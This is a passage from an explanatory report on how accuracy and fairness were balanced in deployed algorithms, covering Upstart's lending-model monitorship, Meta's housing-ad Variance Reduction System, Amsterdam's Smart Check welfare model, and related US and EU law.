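The strictest limit lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 13 percentage points. Its advantage over a constant classifier fell from 21.9 points to 9.0, a loss of 59%. The network lost 30% of its advantage, but its remaining gap was larger, so the last row does not show which model handles fairness better. The row for 0.015 is closer to a like-for-like comparison because the two models' gaps are nearly equal. In that row, the network was about four points more accurate.

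## How has the balance between accuracy and fairness been set in deployed systems?

Benchmarks can measure how much accuracy a fairness objective loses on a particular dataset, but whoever deploys a model still has to decide how much loss to accept. Public documents describe how organisations handled this decision for a US lending model, Meta's housing advertisements and a welfare model in Amsterdam. The lender and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy to give up. Meta and the US government agreed on a limit for unfairness but not for the accuracy lost in meeting it. Amsterdam corrected its model for fairness, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

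### What US law requires of an alternative

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) sets out the traditional test for disparate impact as three questions:

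1. Does the model have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

The third question resembles a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise disparity(f), subject to task loss(f) ≤ task loss(current model) + ε

Here ε is the largest increase in task loss at which the alternative still serves the business need. This constrains task loss rather than unfairness, which is the reverse of the usual approach.

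It also excludes constant classifiers whenever the current model is clearly better than a constant. In the loan example, accepting everyone would raise the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates from 0.43 to 1, but it would also raise the error rate from 20.5% to 55%. It would not meet the lender's need to predict repayment, because it does not distinguish repayers from defaulters.

A better alternative may exist even if ε is zero. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many equally accurate models that select different people, and choose the one with the smallest disparity. For example, another model might make 41 mistakes, like the lender's original model, but accept 52 people from group A and 31 from group B instead of 58 and 25. That would raise the ratio to 0.60.

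Courts have not settled how large ε may be. Some require the alternative to be "equally effective", but in 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development deliberately chose weaker wording, which only requires the alternative to serve the same interests. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a plaintiff must show that the alternative exists and would reduce the disparity, but courts have accepted that it may involve some administrative costs. In practice, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), regulators may ask lenders for evidence that their chosen model is the least discriminatory of those that provide sufficient value, usually profit.

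*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that algorithms make such disputes easier to resolve, because a court can see how much each reduction in disparity would lower performance. It accepts that this calculation cannot determine whether the reduction is worth the lost performance.

### Upstart's lending model

Upstart, a US lending platform, uses a machine-learning model to help lenders approve and price consumer loans, partly based on applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

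The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below the 90% line.

Lenders generally may not use race as a variable in a credit model, so the monitor could not give each group its own threshold. Instead, it tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and training settings, and measured each model's performance and disparities. It would not recommend an alternative that created a significant disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for another group.

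The task loss was Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayments because both affect what investors earn. The monitor published differences in this score in points, but the score's formula and typical value are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether ten points is a large or small share of the total.

To set ε, the monitor estimated how uncertain the current model's error score was. It split past loans into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average of the five scores had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar data the average would fall within 10 points of the reported value about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, so a court would probably find that an alternative no more than 10 points worse served the business equally well.

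Two of the alternatives received most of the attention:

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more, to at least 90% |
| Number of loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

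The last three rows assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor knew they were not, because the model appeared to overpredict defaults, so it gave these estimates less weight than the error score.

The monitor favoured Model 2, which had the best approval ratio for Black applicants of any model within the 10-point limit and predicted defaults as well as the current model. Model 4 was outside the limit and missed more defaulters, although it mislabelled fewer good borrowers. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the method to future versions instead of adopting Model 2.

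### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected this limit on lost accuracy. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes an impasse over the limit.

Upstart tests both models on the same data and examines the differences between their scores. Suppose the current model's error scores on five test sets are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The current model's average is 100, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative's average of 105 falls within the monitor's limit. Upstart would still conclude that the alternative is worse, because the difference is 5 points on every test set.

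Upstart also argued that it could not tolerate the losses that a traditional bank might. Its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because the lenders and investors who fund the loans are highly sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from that period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better than the baseline on two of the five parts of the data. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which variables to remove.

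The monitor was also concerned that a strict standard would make the search for alternative models pointless. Developers tune the current model to do well on the chosen measure of accuracy, so alternatives will often do worse on it. If any loss of accuracy disqualifies an alternative, a lender will rarely adopt one, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". It noted that some lenders instead allow losses up to a fixed limit, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy.

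Upstart's comparison is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, because it tests both on the same easy and difficult cases. But neither method directly measures whether the difference matters to the business, which is the legal question. The monitor calculated that with 15 test results instead of five, its limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would then have barely passed, even though its expected effect on investors would have been the same.

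No court ruled on the dispute, and the monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90. It also developed a new search method that trains the model against an adversary, but it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio was below 0.80, because of operating costs. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

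### The change in US credit rules in 2026

The monitor relied partly on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's official commentary said that a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate in their impact".

That part of the regulation has since changed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the White House ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued a final rule to carry out the order, and the rule took effect on July 21. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments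 and said most opposed the rule.

Regulation B therefore no longer supports a claim that a lender should have adopted a less discriminatory model. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several federal actions to reduce fair-lending supervision and enforcement. But the rule is the bureau's interpretation of the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with it. The rule also does not amend the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

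The new rule also restricts for-profit special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit or better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitorship. It would have used applicants' neighbourhoods to offer lower rates to traditionally disadvantaged borrowers, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they could not endorse it.

### Meta's housing advertisements

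In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

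Meta runs an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an advertisement. As *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* explains, the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advertisement. It plays the role of accuracy here because it directs advertisements to the people most likely to respond. If those predictions differ by race or sex, the audience can be skewed even when the advertiser did not target any group.

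The new system measures the skew by counting impressions, the number of times the advertisement appears on someone's screen:

Variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

A group's actual share is its share of the advertisement's impressions. Its eligible share is its share of all the advertising recently shown to people the advertiser was trying to reach. If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and the actual shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the advertisement runs and adjusts the bids to bring the actual shares closer to the eligible shares.

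Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on how many housing advertisements had to have a low variance. The targets rose in three steps during that year. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

| Advertisements | Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Final target | Reported, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
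| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

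Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted as reviewer, obtained the same figures from Meta's aggregated data. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse counted advertisements with incomplete data as failures. The figures for race are estimates based on people's surnames and where they live. Using artificial data, Guidehouse found that these figures depend on how certain an estimate of a person's race must be before it counts.

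The targets don't limit how much the system may harm advertisers or users. Meta could satisfy them by ignoring its predictions and showing each advertisement to eligible people at random, in proportion to how much advertising each person normally sees. The variance would be close to zero, but many people who saw the advertisement would have no interest in it. Meta has a commercial reason not to do this, since advertisers want responses.

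*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* measured the system's effects using 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one run with the system and one without. Each advertisement had a budget of $20. The researchers activated the system by labelling advertisements for other products as housing. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%.

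Some of this was levelling down, since fewer people from both groups saw a hair product advertisement in four of its six tests. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system, so the extra cost was avoidable. These campaigns were small, and results may differ for large ones.

The paper also criticises the settlement for counting impressions rather than people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal treatment if equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see it. Every advertisement also counts equally towards the targets, however large its audience. In a sample of US political advertisements from 2024, the largest 19% received about 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could leave the largest ones skewed and still meet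 the 81% target for race. The paper presents this as a loophole and has no evidence that Meta uses it.

Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. The figure was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as credit or employment, and 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but the results suggest that the system changes who sees an advertisement much less when there is no agreed limit. Court oversight of the housing targets was due to end on June 27, 2026.

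### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on the city's documents and tests the city ran for the journalists.

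The model used 15 features, none of them an explicit protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic background. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. In this case a positive decision is bad for the applicant, because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch citizens differently on every measure that Lighthouse Reports calculated:

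| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without problems who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The disparity in the last row is the reverse of that in the other rows, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second row (which it calls the false positive share) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

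A model that flags nobody satisfies this criterion perfectly, with a false positive share of zero in every group. A model that flags everyone does not, because its false positive shares would be about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, the proportions who had no problems (the second row divided by the third). The city's aim of finding more problems per investigation ruled out flagging nobody, but did not determine how much performance the city would give up for a smaller gap.

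When Amsterdam tried its original model on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the opposite among the other applicants. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. The city wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

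The city used the reweighted model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the disparities returned in a different form. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but they were about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

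Part of the failure probably came from setting the threshold too low, which the city could have corrected. Staff had considered more than half of the applications in the training data worth investigating, but in ordinary practice they flagged only about 7% of the population. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months, and the original labels also depended on caseworkers' subjective judgements.

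Reweighting had side effects even before the pilot. It substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants in false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports overstates its case by calling the first effect mathematically guaranteed, because a model can reduce several gaps at once even when it cannot close them all.

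The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies many systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness criterion, and Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups or acceptable loss of accuracy.
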